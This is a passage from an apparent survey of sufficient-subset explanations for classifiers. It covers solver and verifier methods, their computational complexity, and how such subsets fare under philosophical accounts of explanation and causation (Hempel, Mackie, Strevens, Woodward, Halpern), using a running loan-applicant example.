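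They also argue that a subset is often too crude, and replace it with a short weighted sum that must match the model's output exactly for the person concerned. In their example, an applicant gets an interest rate of 8%. A low debt ratio contributes −3 percentage points and a short credit history contributes +11. A subset would list both features without showing that one lowers the rate and the other raises it. However, the weighted sum is closer to a feature attribution and no longer shows the applicant which facts are enough by themselves.

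### Proving sufficiency with a solver

Unlike sampling, solver-based methods can prove that no exception exists. The early ones, from around 2018 and 2019, translated the model into a logical formula and combined greedy deletion with a general-purpose solver. For each feature, the solver looks for an input that matches the original on every other feature still held fixed but gets a different class. If no such input exists, the method drops the feature. If the solver finds one, called a counterexample, the feature stays.

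The *Sufficient Reasons* page in the documentation for PyXAI, a Python library, has an example small enough to check by hand. The model adds up scores from three decision trees and returns class 1 if the total is positive. With two of the four features held fixed, the other two can affect the trees in four ways, which give totals of 0.9, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9. All are positive, so the two fixed features suffice for class 1.

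Listing the cases like this becomes impractical for large models. A faster check finds each tree's worst score separately and adds these scores up. In this example, the total is −0.3 + 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.4, so the check fails to confirm a subset that is sufficient. This happens because the three worst scores never occur together. The check never passes an insufficient subset, but it may keep features that could be removed.

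Methods for neural networks face the same choice. They use a verifier, a program that tries to prove that a network's output stays the same throughout a range of inputs. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2025) reports that minimal subsets can be computed for networks with about 20 to 60 ReLUs, units that output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Modern image networks can have hundreds of thousands of ReLUs. On networks with about 230,000, with a limit of 60 seconds per query, the standard approach ran for hours on each image without finding a counterexample, so it never showed that any pixel in its subset was necessary.

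They illustrate the problem with a small network trained on breast cancer data with nine features. Standard deletion proves that features 1 to 5 and 8 can vary, finds a counterexample for feature 6, and times out on 7 and 9. It returns {6, 7, 9}, although 7 and 9 may be included only because their checks timed out.

De Palma and colleagues propose to label feature 7 "unknown" instead and let it vary in the later queries. The verifier then finds counterexamples for both 8 and 9. The result is {6, 7, 8, 9}, with 7 marked as unknown and the others as decisive. This describes feature 7 more accurately, and on large networks the method finds counterexamples where the standard approach finds none. But "decisive" is a strong word for feature 8, since the standard run proved that 8 can vary safely as long as 7 stays fixed.

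The order of testing causes trouble here too. Earlier methods such as VeriX+ sped up deletion by testing features in batches, but they still needed an order. A good order puts the unimportant features first, so choosing one requires knowing what the explanation was supposed to reveal. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by calculating bounds on how much a whole group of features could change the output, and releasing the group if the bounds are safe. Testing the features one at a time and then releasing all those that passed would be a mistake, because Ana would still get the loan if she lost either her guarantor or her high income, but not if she lost both.

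On one MNIST network, VeriX+ took 57 seconds per image and returned 160 pixels on average, while FAME took 6 seconds and returned 122. A final run with an exact solver made FAME's subsets minimal, which reduced the average to 114 pixels and brought the total time to 34 seconds. Even before that run, FAME's subsets were smaller on average than VeriX+'s minimal ones, so minimality does not guarantee a small subset. FAME was faster on all four networks tested, though on one its subsets were slightly larger (333 pixels against 313).

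These sizes also show the limits of the approach. The guarantee required about 15% of the image even though the remaining pixels could change by only 0.05. A person can't understand a list of 114 pixels as a reason, except perhaps when it is shown as a picture.

### Why the smallest subset is hard to find

Faster software can't remove all of this difficulty. To state how hard the problem is, researchers turn it into a yes-or-no question: does a sufficient subset with at most k features exist? Bassan, Eliav and Gur proved the following for networks with ReLUs:

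| Kind of sufficiency | What the question asks | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Is there a small S that keeps the output for the one baseline? | NP-complete |
| Robust | Is there a small S that keeps the output for every z in the range? | Σ₂ᴾ-complete |
| Probabilistic | Is there a small S that keeps the output for a large enough share of z? | NP^PP-hard |

A problem is in NP if a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, meaning in a time that grows no faster than some power of the input's size. Baseline sufficiency is in NP because checking a proposed subset takes one run of the model. But there can be too many subsets to check one by one, since there are about 17 trillion ways to choose ten features out of a hundred. NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, and a quick method for solving one of them would give a quick method for solving every problem in NP. Most computer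 scientists think no such method exists.

With robust sufficiency, even checking one subset is hard, because we have to rule out every possible counterexample. The search for a sufficient subset S therefore contains a second hard search, for a counterexample z. Problems of the form "there is an S such that for all z" make up the class Σ₂ᴾ, the second level of the polynomial hierarchy.

Probabilistic sufficiency replaces "for all z" with a condition on proportions. The class PP covers questions such as whether more than half of all possible inputs have some property, and NP^PP covers searches in which checking each candidate requires answering a question of that kind. A problem described as "hard" for a class, without "complete", is at least as difficult as anything in the class and might be harder.

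Accepting a subset that is only close to the smallest doesn't make the problem much easier in theory. For baseline and probabilistic sufficiency, it is NP-hard to find a subset within a factor of n^(1−a) of the smallest, where n is the number of features and a is any positive number. This rules out almost every useful guarantee, because returning the whole input already comes within a factor of n (unless the empty set is sufficient). For robust sufficiency, the corresponding factor is close to √n, which is 28 for an MNIST image.

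All these results concern the worst case, so they don't show that a particular bank's network is hard to explain. Heuristic methods may often find small subsets in practice. But a vendor who promises the smallest subset for any neural network, quickly and every time, is almost certainly wrong. The results don't rule out finding a merely minimal subset, which is often much easier. For baseline sufficiency, greedy deletion reaches a subset from which no single feature can be removed, and it only has to run the model a modest number of times.

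### Subsets for a whole model

Bassan, Huang and Katz describe many of these problems in the same way. They give each set of features S a value v(S) between 0 and 1, and look for a minimal or smallest S whose value reaches a threshold. For a sufficient subset, v(S) is the probability that the output stays the same when we hold S fixed and sample the other features. For a contrastive subset, it is the probability that the output changes when we sample S and hold the other features fixed. Setting the threshold to 1 for a sufficient subset gives the strict guarantee. Averaging v(S) over all inputs gives a "global" explanation of the model instead of an explanation of one output.

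We saw that adding Ben's clean record to his missing guarantor lowers the probability of refusal from 3/4 to 1/2. But when we average over all applicants, adding the record to the guarantor feature raises the global value from 13/16 to 14/16, because gains for others outweigh Ben's loss. For people with a bad record and no guarantor, for example, the probability of refusal rises from 3/4 to 1. Bassan, Huang and Katz prove that adding a feature never lowers the global value, whatever the model and the distribution.

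Greedy deletion depends on this property. Suppose a model outputs "agree" when two dice both show a six or neither does, and the input is a double six. If we fix one die and reroll the other, the output stays the same with probability 1/6. If we reroll both, the probability is 26/36, or about 0.72. With a threshold of 0.7, greedy deletion starts with both dice and can't remove either, although the empty set would pass. Greedy deletion can't get stuck this way when it looks for global subsets.

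As a result, if the distribution is a finite dataset, a computer can quickly find a minimal global subset for any model that runs quickly. Finding a minimal probabilistic subset for one output is NP-hard for neural networks, even on a finite dataset. If the features vary independently, it is NP-hard even for a single decision tree. But the global subset doesn't answer Ben's question, because with a threshold of 1 it contains every feature that ever makes a difference. For the lender, that means income, record and guarantor for everyone.

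Calautti, Malizia and Molinaro, in *Explaining Classification Through Global Sufficient Reasons and its Complexity*, use "global sufficient reason" differently, to mean a condition that guarantees a given class for anyone who meets it. "Has a guarantor" is such a condition for approval. This is closer to what a future applicant wants to know. They prefer conditions that cover as many inputs as possible, and they also allow conditions that compare features. In their loan example, a bank approves anyone with stable employment whose debt status equals their credit history, meaning either no debt and poor credit, or debt and good credit. Checking such a condition is easy for a perceptron, which decides from one weighted sum, but coNP-complete for neural networks, which is the difficulty of ruling out every counterexample.

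### What a user may conclude from an approximate subset

For large models, the subset found will usually be approximate in some way, and what it can still be used for depends on how it was checked.

| Check | What follows | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| One baseline | The output survives that one replacement | Every other replacement |
| n random samples, none of which changed the output | With 95% confidence, at most about 3/n of inputs from that distribution change it | Which inputs those are, and what happens under another distribution |
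| An automated search found no counterexample | That search failed | Whether a counterexample exists |
| A proof of sufficiency, but not of minimality | The subset suffices throughout the stated range | Whether every feature in it is needed |
| A proof about a simplified copy of the model | The subset suffices for the copy | Whether it suffices for the model itself |

The fourth row is the most common result of the recent solver-based methods, and it is easy to misread. Suppose the lender's software reports that Ana's guarantor and age were enough for approval. She can rely on this, but age may be listed only because the verifier ran out of time, so she can't conclude that the model uses her age. If she suspects discrimination, she should ask for a counterexample, a form that matches hers on the guarantor, differs on age, and gets refused. A regulator could confirm one by running the model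 once. No such form exists for this model, but a verifier that ran out of time would not have shown that.

A model can also use a feature that is missing from the list. The subset {guarantor} is exactly sufficient and as small as possible. It leaves out Ana's income, but her income would have decided the case if she had had no guarantor.

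## Judging the subset as an argument from a law

Once a solver has proved that Ben's low income and missing guarantor are sufficient, anyone can deduce the refusal from them. The most influential mid-twentieth-century account of scientific explanation held that to explain an event is to deduce it from a law and some particular facts. A robustly sufficient subset fits this account well, but is open to many of the same objections.

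### Deducing the output

The account is called deductive-nomological, from the Greek "nomos", meaning law. *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (Hempel and Oppenheim, 1948) begins with the example of a thermometer plunged into hot water. The mercury drops briefly because the glass warms and expands first, leaving more room for the mercury. It then rises because the mercury warms too and expands more than the glass does. Facts about this thermometer and laws about mercury and glass together entail the drop and the rise.

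Hempel and Oppenheim set four conditions for a sound explanation:

- The explanandum follows logically from the explanans.
- The explanans contains general laws, and the deduction needs them.
- Someone could, at least in principle, test the explanans by experiment or observation.
- Every sentence in the explanans is true.

Ben's refusal meets all four:

- **Law:** The model refuses every application with a low income and no guarantor.
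- **Fact:** Ben's application has a low income and no guarantor.
- **Conclusion:** The model refuses Ben's application.

The first line is the claim that the subset is robustly sufficient. The lender's whole rule could also serve as the law, since it entails that narrower claim.

The weaker kinds of sufficiency don't fit as well. Baseline sufficiency concerns what the model does with one altered form, which usually isn't Ben's, so it entails nothing about him. Probabilistic sufficiency is closer to Hempel's later inductive-statistical account. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Explanation*, such an explanation is good to the extent that it makes the outcome highly probable. By that standard, adding Ben's clean record to his missing guarantor makes the explanation worse, because it lowers the probability of refusal. It's also hard to see why anyone would settle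 for a probability when the model is deterministic and the whole form is available.

Hempel and Oppenheim also thought that a fully adequate explanation could have served as a prediction. If someone explains that a car overturned because a tyre burst at high speed, we couldn't have predicted the accident from that information alone. A letter that lists "low income, no guarantor" is incomplete in the same way, because Ben can't tell from it that these two facts were enough. Adding "whatever else was on your form" supplies the missing law.

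### Irrelevant facts

Henry Kyburg objected to the account with an example about salt that someone has put a spell on. All hexed salt dissolves in water, this salt is hexed, and therefore it dissolves. The premises are true and the deduction needs the law, but the spell has nothing to do with why the salt dissolves.

Requiring minimality easily solves this problem. Salt dissolves without the spell, so we can remove "hexed" and keep the guarantee. Likewise, "the model approves everyone of Ana's age who has a guarantor" is still true if we remove her age.

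Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, argue instead that irrelevant premises make an explanation worse but don't stop it from being one. They consider adding claims about hexed salt to the ordinary law, or replacing that law with the false claim that "all and only hexed salt dissolves". Kyburg's version falls between these two, because it replaces the ordinary law, but with a true claim, "all hexed salt dissolves". It meets the four conditions, so we have to add minimality as a further requirement.

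Minimality helps less with Wesley Salmon's example of a man who takes birth control pills and doesn't become pregnant. Suppose the pills always work. Then being male is sufficient for not becoming pregnant, and so is taking the pills. Each is a minimal sufficient subset, so requiring minimality doesn't rule out either one. We think only his sex explains the result because we know the pills act on processes his body doesn't have, and a table of inputs and outputs doesn't contain that knowledge.

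Even Ana's age can reappear in the explanation if we choose the wrong range of forms. Suppose she is 62, and every applicant over 60 in the lender's files happens to have a guarantor. If we check only the forms in those files, being over 60 is enough for approval, and requiring a minimal subset doesn't rule out age, because age is the only feature in it.

Philosophers call this an accidental generalisation. One of Hempel's examples was that all members of the Greensbury School Board for 1964 are bald, which doesn't explain why any particular member is bald. Unlike accidental generalisations, laws also support claims about what would have happened in other cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Scientific Explanation* record that Hempel accepted this difference but thought such claims were too problematic to use in defining laws. We can test such claims on a model. We submit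 a form for a 62-year-old with a low income and no guarantor, and the model refuses it. The formula for robust sufficiency, M(x_S, z_R), includes this test by combining Ana's age with other people's entries.

### Deductions that run backwards

The puzzle of the tower and its shadow, which philosophers usually tell about a flagpole, counts against this account too, because the deductions in both directions meet the four conditions. Ben's case has the same problem:

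- **Law:** The model approves every application with a guarantor.
- **Fact:** The model refused Ben's application.
- **Conclusion:** Ben's application has no guarantor.

This argument is valid and its premises are true, but the refusal is not the reason Ben has no guarantor. He may never have asked anyone. Requiring minimality does not rule out this argument, because it uses only one fact and needs that fact.

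The definition of a sufficient subset excludes this argument only by stipulating that inputs do the explaining and an output is what gets explained. The deductive-nomological account does not justify that choice. Buijsman (2023), in *Why and How Should We Explain AI?*, points out that causes can account for the asymmetry, since the object causes the shadow and not the reverse. The entries on Ben's form likewise cause the output.

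The stipulation also gets the direction of explanation right only if the thing being explained is the model's output. If a model estimates the heights of flagpoles from photographs of their shadows, the length of a shadow explains the model's estimate but not why the pole is that tall. In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) likewise distinguish explanations of models from scientific explanations, which they take to include deductive-nomological ones.

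### Mackie's INUS conditions

In 1965 the philosopher J. L. Mackie used sufficient conditions to analyse causes. Suppose a short circuit starts a house fire. The short circuit isn't sufficient alone, since something flammable also has to be nearby. It isn't necessary either, since a dropped cigarette could have started a fire. But it is a necessary part of a set of conditions that together are sufficient. Mackie called this an INUS condition, an insufficient but necessary part of an unnecessary but sufficient condition.

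Ana's high income is an INUS condition of her approval. It's insufficient without her clean record, and the two together are sufficient but unnecessary, because a guarantor would also be enough. Her clean record is an INUS condition too. Her guarantor is sufficient alone, and Mackie covered such cases with the phrase "at least an INUS condition". Her age doesn't qualify, because it belongs to no minimal sufficient subset. In general, a feature of someone's form is at least an INUS condition of the output exactly when it appears in one of that person's minimal robustly sufficient subsets.

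For Mackie, a factor was a cause on a particular occasion only if it was an INUS condition and no sufficient condition without it was present. Ben's low income meets this requirement because the other route to refusal, a bad record and no guarantor, was absent. His missing guarantor meets it too, because it is part of both routes. But Ana's guarantor fails because her income and record were also sufficient, and they fail because she had a guarantor. On this definition, nothing on Ana's form caused her approval. This seems wrong, and it is a known difficulty when two sufficient conditions are present at once. A list of minimal subsets avoids the problem by including both routes, but we can't tell from it which of them, if either, produced the output.

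### Strevens's removal procedure

Michael Strevens's *Depth* bases its account of explanation on removing what isn't needed. We start with true statements about the causes of an event and the laws connecting them, which together entail that the event happened. The steps of the deduction have to follow the steps of the causal process. Then we remove details or make them less specific as far as we can while the rest still entails the event. Whatever remains made a difference to whether the event happened.

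Greedy deletion does much the same when it removes Ben's age and record. But a minimal subset can only include or omit a feature. If Ben's form gave his income as £21,000 and the model counted anything below £30,000 as low, the subset would contain the exact figure. Strevens would replace it with "below £30,000", because the exact figure made no difference.

If we make the facts less specific without limit, however, Ana's explanation becomes "she had either a guarantor or both a high income and a clean record". This entails approval and commits us to less than either of her subsets. Strevens excludes such combinations by requiring an explanation to be cohesive, which roughly means it must describe one kind of causal process. Minimal subsets don't need this requirement because they never contain an "or".

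A sufficient subset also doesn't show the causal process that produced the output. Suppose the lender's program checks for a guarantor first and stops if it finds one, so it approves Ana without reading her income or record. Her income and record still form a sufficient subset, but they played no part in producing this output, so on Strevens's account they don't explain it. A program that checked income and record first would never reach her guarantor. Both programs give the same output for every form, so they have the same sufficient subsets.

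### Whether the account applies to neural networks

Erasmus and colleagues argue that the deductive-nomological account applies to neural networks as it does to anything else. Their example is an 18-layer network that rates the density of breast tissue in mammograms. To explain one rating, we list the network's structure, its weights (the internal numbers set by training) and the image's pixel values. The rating follows from these and the rule that the network returns the most probable class.

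The list would contain millions of numbers, but they don't think this matters. If a simple law entails an output, so does any longer set of laws that entails the simple one, and a long deduction is as valid as a short one. A complex explanation is harder to understand, but it's still an explanation. On this view, accurate networks are as explainable as simple models but harder to understand.

They reserve the word "interpretation" for turning one explanation into another that is easier to understand. If a network computes the absolute value of a number, we can say more simply that it returns the input whenever the input is positive. A robustly sufficient subset gives Ben a simpler explanation in the same way, by replacing the whole network with one generalisation about forms like his.

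Their central argument seems correct, but it shows only that an explanation can be complex and still be an explanation, not that a list of weights is one in the first place. Their sketch also includes the output among the premises. Taken literally, that would make the law unnecessary to derive the output, which violates Hempel and Oppenheim's second condition. Removing the output from the premises easily fixes this.

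Páez replies in *Axe the X in XAI* that their thesis is either trivial or false. It is trivial if "explanation" just means whatever produced the output, known or unknown, and false if the thesis means that someone can always give a true description of what produced the output.

Páez argues that laws connecting inputs to outputs are impossible, because no class of inputs will inevitably produce the correct decision. But the explanandum is the decision the model made, correct or not, and a robustly sufficient subset describes a class of inputs that always produces that decision. Páez also says that the same features may not give the same prediction again. This can be true if someone retrains the model, but not if the model stays fixed, and he later writes that a trained model "does not behave stochastically".

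He also argues that we can't make sense of how the inputs relate to the output, because a network transforms the inputs many times and each input's effect depends on the others. Erasmus and colleagues can accept this, since it concerns understanding. Hempel and Oppenheim had already refused to judge explanations by how familiar they feel, because familiarity varies from person to person.

Páez's third argument is that nobody can know whether a description of the weights is true, because nobody can verify the weights. He notes that many different settings of the weights can fit the training data equally well. This is a problem for someone inferring the weights from data, but the lender can read them from a file. Ben can't, so the argument does apply to outsiders. Even then, Hempel and Oppenheim required only that the explanans be true, not that anyone be certain of it. The problem also affects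 sufficient subsets less, because two networks that give the same outputs have the same sufficient subsets.

Páez is more persuasive about statistical explanation. Erasmus and colleagues propose using details of the training process as statistical laws, which would explain why a network is usually accurate. As Páez says, this changes what is being explained from one output to an accuracy rate, and they don't say how details of training could be laws.

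The two sides also disagree about accounts based on causes and mechanisms. Erasmus and colleagues treat signals passing between a network's units as causal interactions. Páez regards this as an analogy, because the network is a mathematical object. He says the real causal processes in the hardware cannot be matched to the mathematical operations. That claim seems too strong, since engineers design computers so that physical states correspond reliably to the numbers in a calculation.

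### Whether a trained function is a law

In his best argument, Páez quotes Hempel's 1965 statement that a finite conjunction of sentences about particular cases doesn't qualify as a law. He says a description of a trained model is such a conjunction, because it lists the values of particular weights.

This is true of the weights but not of the function they compute. "The model refuses every application with a low income and no guarantor" applies to any number of future applicants. The statement also differs from Hempel and Oppenheim's example of an accidental truth, that every apple in a certain basket is red. A green apple wouldn't turn red if we put it in the basket, but the model would refuse a new application with those two entries. Páez himself calls models "akin to a law of nature" earlier in the same chapter, where he argues that accounts of how to explain single events can't explain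 a whole model.

The generalisation does mention one particular object, the lender's model, which Hempel and Oppenheim didn't allow in a fundamental law. But they did allow it in a derivative law, such as one about bodies falling on the moon. They explained Galileo's law of falling bodies using Newton's laws together with the mass and radius of the earth. In much the same way, we could derive the model's behaviour from the laws of physics together with facts about the computer and its program. (Their formal definition requires derivation from fundamental laws alone, which seems to exclude Galileo's law too.)

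Even so, the lender can change this "law" by retraining the model. Biology and economics also rely on generalisations with exceptions or a narrow scope, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that philosophers disagree about whether these are laws or can explain without being laws. It is probably better to say that the trained function serves as a law while the model stays fixed, which is enough to deduce Ben's refusal.

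How much the deduction explains is a separate question. Erasmus and Brunet (2022) discuss Philip Kitcher's view that science advances understanding by deriving many phenomena from few patterns of argument in *Interpretability and Unification*, a reply to a critic. They concede that a description of a network may explain only that network's outputs, but maintain that it is still an explanation. Kitcher's view gives a reason to prefer small subsets, because they cover more cases. "Has a guarantor" covers half of all possible forms, while "high income and clean record" covers only a quarter.

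We can also ask why the generalisation about Ben's form is true. We can deduce it from the model's full table of inputs and outputs, but only because the table already contains the rows it describes. Hempel and Oppenheim noticed a similar problem in physics but had no general solution. Kepler's laws follow from the combination of Kepler's laws and Boyle's law, but the combination doesn't explain them.

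A better answer has to use more than the outputs. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) argues that neural networks contain implicit explanations, which researchers can extract by studying the networks' internal causes. If so, researchers could explain the generalisation by what happens inside the network. *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back* (Räz, 2024) treats the learned function as something researchers can explain using both the model and its training procedure. For the lender, this would mean finding out how training on past loans led the model to refuse people with low incomes and no guarantors.

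## Judging the subset as a statement of causes

Cases like the flagpole and its shadow persuaded many philosophers that an explanation has to cite causes. Ben's low income and missing guarantor look like causes of his refusal, since the lender's computer read both from his form before it returned "refuse". But this subset fits some definitions of a cause better than others.

### What would happen with other inputs

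James Woodward's *Making Things Happen* (2003) defines X as a cause of Y if some intervention on X would change Y. An intervention on X is a change to X that can affect Y only through X. Editing the income entry on Ben's form is such an intervention, and it would turn his refusal into an approval, so the entry is a cause of the output.

Buijsman (2022), in *Defining Explanation and Explanatory Depth in XAI*, applies Woodward's account of explanation to machine learning. To explain why a model M gave its output for an input x, we need a generalisation G that is right about x and also about at least one input with a different output:

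G(x) = M(x), and for some other input x′, G(x′) = M(x′) ≠ M(x)

(G may be slightly inaccurate.) A sufficient subset meets only the first half of this. "The model refuses everyone with a low income and no guarantor" covers four of the sixteen possible forms, and all four get the same output. Buijsman makes a similar objection to LORE, a tool that gives a rule for the actual output and lists changes that would reverse it. In one example, the rule covers a young clerk with an income of 800, and according to the list, an income above 900 would lead to approval. We don't learn what happens at 850, and no single rule covers both cases.

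Minimality supplies part of what is missing. Because Ben's subset is minimal, the model must approve at least one applicant with a low income and at least one without a guarantor. But Ben can't tell what else is on those applicants' forms. We could fix this by adding a sentence: "Among applicants with a clean record, the model refuses those with a low income and no guarantor, and approves everyone else." This sentence correctly gives the model's decision on all eight forms it covers, and it satisfies Woodward's definition.

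A counterfactual without a generalisation doesn't satisfy it either. If the Earth had been much heavier, a baseball would have dropped before reaching a window, and the window would have survived. This is true, but it explains little to anyone who doesn't know how gravity works. Buijsman also cites a 2021 experiment by van der Waa and colleagues, in which people who saw two counterfactual cases did no better than people who saw no explanation. People who saw a rule got better at identifying the factor behind a decision, but not at predicting the system's behaviour, which a good generalisation should help with.

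### What makes one explanation deeper than another

On this account, an explanation is deeper if its generalisation is more abstract, broader or more accurate. Suppose a pigeon has learned to peck at anything red, and it pecks at a scarlet card. "Because the card was red" is a better explanation than "because it was scarlet", since it also covers pecks at other shades of red. But an explanation can be too abstract. "Because the card was red, or food, or a tickle on the chin" covers even more cases but is a worse explanation. Buijsman therefore also asks for specificity, which excludes alternatives that make no difference once we know the card is red.

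Specificity counts in favour of Ana's minimal subsets. The explanation "She had a guarantor, or both a high income and a clean record" is like the pigeon's list, because her guarantor was enough to determine the decision, whatever her income and record.

Subsets of pixels do worse on abstraction. One classifier labelled a photograph of a dragonfly on a yellow shovel "banana", but labelled it correctly when the shovel was red or blue. A list of yellow pixels might be sufficient for "banana", but "the picture is mostly yellow" is probably a better explanation, because it should also apply to pictures where the yellow is somewhere else.

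Buijsman's notion of breadth includes how many models a generalisation covers. A network learned to recognise tench, a kind of fish, by detecting human fingers, because anglers were holding the fish in most of the training photographs. A sufficient subset might expose this by including the fingers. The deeper explanation is that models pick up irrelevant features that correlate with the right answer in their training data, which also explains why a hiring system might reject women for engineering jobs. A robustly sufficient subset is perfectly accurate within its range but describes only one model.

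### The actual causes of Ana's approval

Woodward's definition tells us which entries can affect the output. It is a further question which of them caused Ana's approval in particular. Philosophers and computer scientists call this actual causation, and the most widely used formal treatment comes from Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl. Chockler and Halpern (2024), in *Explaining Image Classifiers*, use Halpern's modified version. It represents a situation by variables and equations that fix their values. For the lender, the one equation that matters is

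output = (high income AND clean record) OR guarantor

A set of facts X is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

1. The facts in X are true and the outcome occurred.
2. We can change all the variables in X, while holding some other variables (or none) at their actual values, so that the outcome no longer occurs.
3. No smaller part of X meets the second condition.

Ana's guarantor fails the second condition. If we remove the guarantor, her income and record still get her approved, and holding them at their actual values doesn't change that. Her income and record also fail, separately and together, because she still has her guarantor. But if we remove her guarantor and lower her income, the model refuses her, and neither change would have been enough alone. So {guarantor, income} is an actual cause of her approval, and so is {guarantor, record}. Each contains one feature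 from each of her two sufficient subsets, because the model approves her as long as either subset is unchanged.

Ben's low income and his lack of a guarantor are both actual causes of the lender's refusal, since changing either would have got him the loan.

These causes are the same as Ana's and Ben's contrastive subsets. Kelly and Chockler prove in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (2025) that causes and contrastive subsets are the same whenever the inputs don't affect one another. A sufficient subset is therefore usually not a cause in Halpern's sense, even when every input in it is part of some cause.

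Some people will find it odd that Ana's guarantor did not cause her approval. Halpern makes this less odd by counting any part of a cause as a cause, so her guarantor, income and record qualify but her age does not. Sander Beckers changes the definition instead. As *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) points out, Halpern's definition of a cause contains no sufficiency condition, and Beckers adds one. The cause must belong to a group of facts that guarantees the outcome, and the rest of the group must not guarantee it without the cause. This requirement, which is close to Mackie's INUS condition, is only part of Beckers's test, but Ana's guarantor meets it alone.

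### From causes to explanations

Halpern defines an explanation separately, and here sufficiency comes back in. An explanation is relative to a set K of situations, which we can think of as everything the asker considers possible. X explains the outcome relative to K if:

- setting X to its actual values produces the outcome in every situation in K;
- in every situation in K where X and the outcome both hold, at least one fact in X is part of an actual cause;
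- no smaller part of X would do, and X and the outcome hold together in at least one situation in K.

If K contains every possible form, Ana's guarantor passes all of these, so it explains her approval without being an actual cause of it. Chockler and Halpern defend a similar result for an election in which one vote is enough to win and several people vote for the candidate. "A voted for the candidate" explains the victory, although the actual cause is all the votes for the candidate together. An earlier adaptation of the definition required the explanation to contain the whole cause. With three potential voters, the only explanation would then be that all three voted for the candidate, which Chockler and Halpern find unreasonable.

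They also prove that we can skip the second condition if the inputs are independent, can take any combination of values, and are the only things that directly affect the output. A smallest change to Ana's form that would reverse the output must alter something in the sufficient subset, because otherwise the subset would still guarantee approval. The features altered by such a change form an actual cause, so the subset contains at least part of an actual cause. Under these assumptions, every minimal robustly sufficient subset is an explanation in Halpern's sense.

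The set K lets the definition account for what people already know. *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) repeats an example from the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors, in which someone who already knows that Mr Johansson worked with asbestos for years won't accept that fact as the explanation of his lung cancer. If Ben already knows he has no guarantor, K contains only forms without one, and "low income" is a complete explanation. But if he knows everything on his form, K contains only that form, and no fact on it can explain the refusal. He still doesn't know the lender's rule, but this version of the definition assumes that he does.

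### Images, absences and rare events

Chockler and Halpern treat each pixel of an image as an input variable. Because almost no small set of pixels guarantees a class in every possible image, they allow partial explanations with two scores. The score β is the probability that setting the pixels to their actual values produces the class. A cat's head has a high β if pasting it onto other pictures usually makes the classifier return "cat". The score α is the probability that at least one of the explanation's pixels is part of an actual cause of the class, given that the image contains those pixel values and gets that class.

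A partial explanation can leave out something important. If only one applicant in a hundred has a guarantor, "low income" explains Ben's refusal with α = 1 and β = 0.99, even though getting a guarantor was one of the two ways he could have got the loan.

This problem is worse when a classifier's output is that something is absent. Most scans show no brain tumour, so almost any pixel value goes with "no tumour". If a pixel's value helps to explain the output "tumour" in one scan, the same pixel will have a different value in an ordinary scan. That value gets a high β because the output is nearly always "no tumour". It also gets a high α, because changing it along with certain other pixels would typically produce "tumour". Yet nobody would accept one pixel as the reason to believe that a patient has no tumour.

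Chockler and Halpern keep the definition but would calculate the probabilities from patients whom doctors suspect of having a tumour, and would require both scores to be very close to 1. The explanation then has to include pixels from all the likely tumour sites. Most of this effect probably comes from the change of population, since at a prevalence below 1% even a useless pixel could have a β above 0.99. They also suggest covering the scan with a net of pixels that can't belong to a tumour, spaced more closely than the width of the smallest tumour. They had not built a working version. Existing tools begin by ranking pixels, and there is no obvious ranking when a tumour could be anywhere.

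For ordinary labels, Kelly and Chockler have a working tool that finds sets of pixels that keep the class when everything else is black, which is baseline sufficiency. On three networks, these sets averaged about 4% of the image. They can be fragile. One set was enough for "ladybird", but restoring ten or twenty more pixels from the same photograph (the paper gives both figures) changed the class to a young newt. In another case, the network classified the full picture as "washbasin" with a confidence of 0.6, but its confidence was only 0.04 when given just the sufficient pixels. The tool needed about 53% of the image on average to find pixels that matched the original confidence and whose removal changed the class. A "causal explanation" from such a tool may therefore satisfy the definition against a black background but fail when more of the original photograph is restored.

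### Scores for necessity and sufficiency

Watson, Gultchin and colleagues (2021), in *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency*, also replace yes-or-no conditions with probabilities. For a condition c and an output y, they define

- probability of sufficiency: P(output is y | c holds)
- probability of necessity: P(c holds | output is y)

Suppose all sixteen forms are equally likely, so that the model approves five-eighths of applicants.

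| Condition | Output | Sufficiency | Necessity |
|---|---|---|---|
| guarantor | approve | 1 | 4/5 |
| high income and clean record | approve | 1 | 2/5 |
| either of the above | approve | 1 | 1 |
| low income and no guarantor | refuse | 1 | 2/3 |

The necessity column shows that Ben's subset accounts for two-thirds of refusals, so he can see that there is another way to be refused. He could not learn this from the sufficient subset alone.

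However, this kind of necessity is not causal by itself. Pearl's probability of necessity is the fraction of approved people with a guarantor who would have been refused without one. Here it is 3/4, because a quarter of them also have a high income and a clean record. Watson and colleagues instead measure the fraction of approved people who have a guarantor, which is 4/5. Neither number describes Ana, who would certainly have been approved without her guarantor. Both also depend on who applies, so the lender could change them by advertising to different customers, without altering the model.

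Their algorithm searches all subsets of features and returns every minimal one that reaches a chosen level of sufficiency. In a test on 100 applicants from a German credit dataset, the rules from Anchors fell below the 0.9 threshold for 14% of applicants, while their algorithm's rules met it for every applicant. They acknowledge that the search is practical only with a modest number of features.

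### Causes inside the model and causes in the world

The examples so far have changed entries on the form, but Ana may care more about changes to her life. Suppose she plans to leave her job, and the lender tells her that her guarantor is enough for approval. This is true of the model. But if her guarantor is her employer, she will lose both her income and her guarantor when she resigns, and the model will reject her next application. The subset guarantees approval as long as the guarantor entry stays "yes", but it doesn't show what would keep that entry from changing.

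To advise Ana well, we need to know how the facts behind the entries affect one another. Watson and colleagues give the example of a 23-year-old man from the German data whom their model turned down. When they let each feature vary independently, the suggested changes included being 65 and owning a home. When they added equations linking the features, the suggestions included being 24, because changing his age also changed other features that depend on it. The recommended changes therefore depend on assumptions about the world that aren't in the model. The example doesn't show that waiting a year would probably have got him the loan, because Watson and colleagues assumed the equations for illustration and set the required probability of sufficiency to zero.

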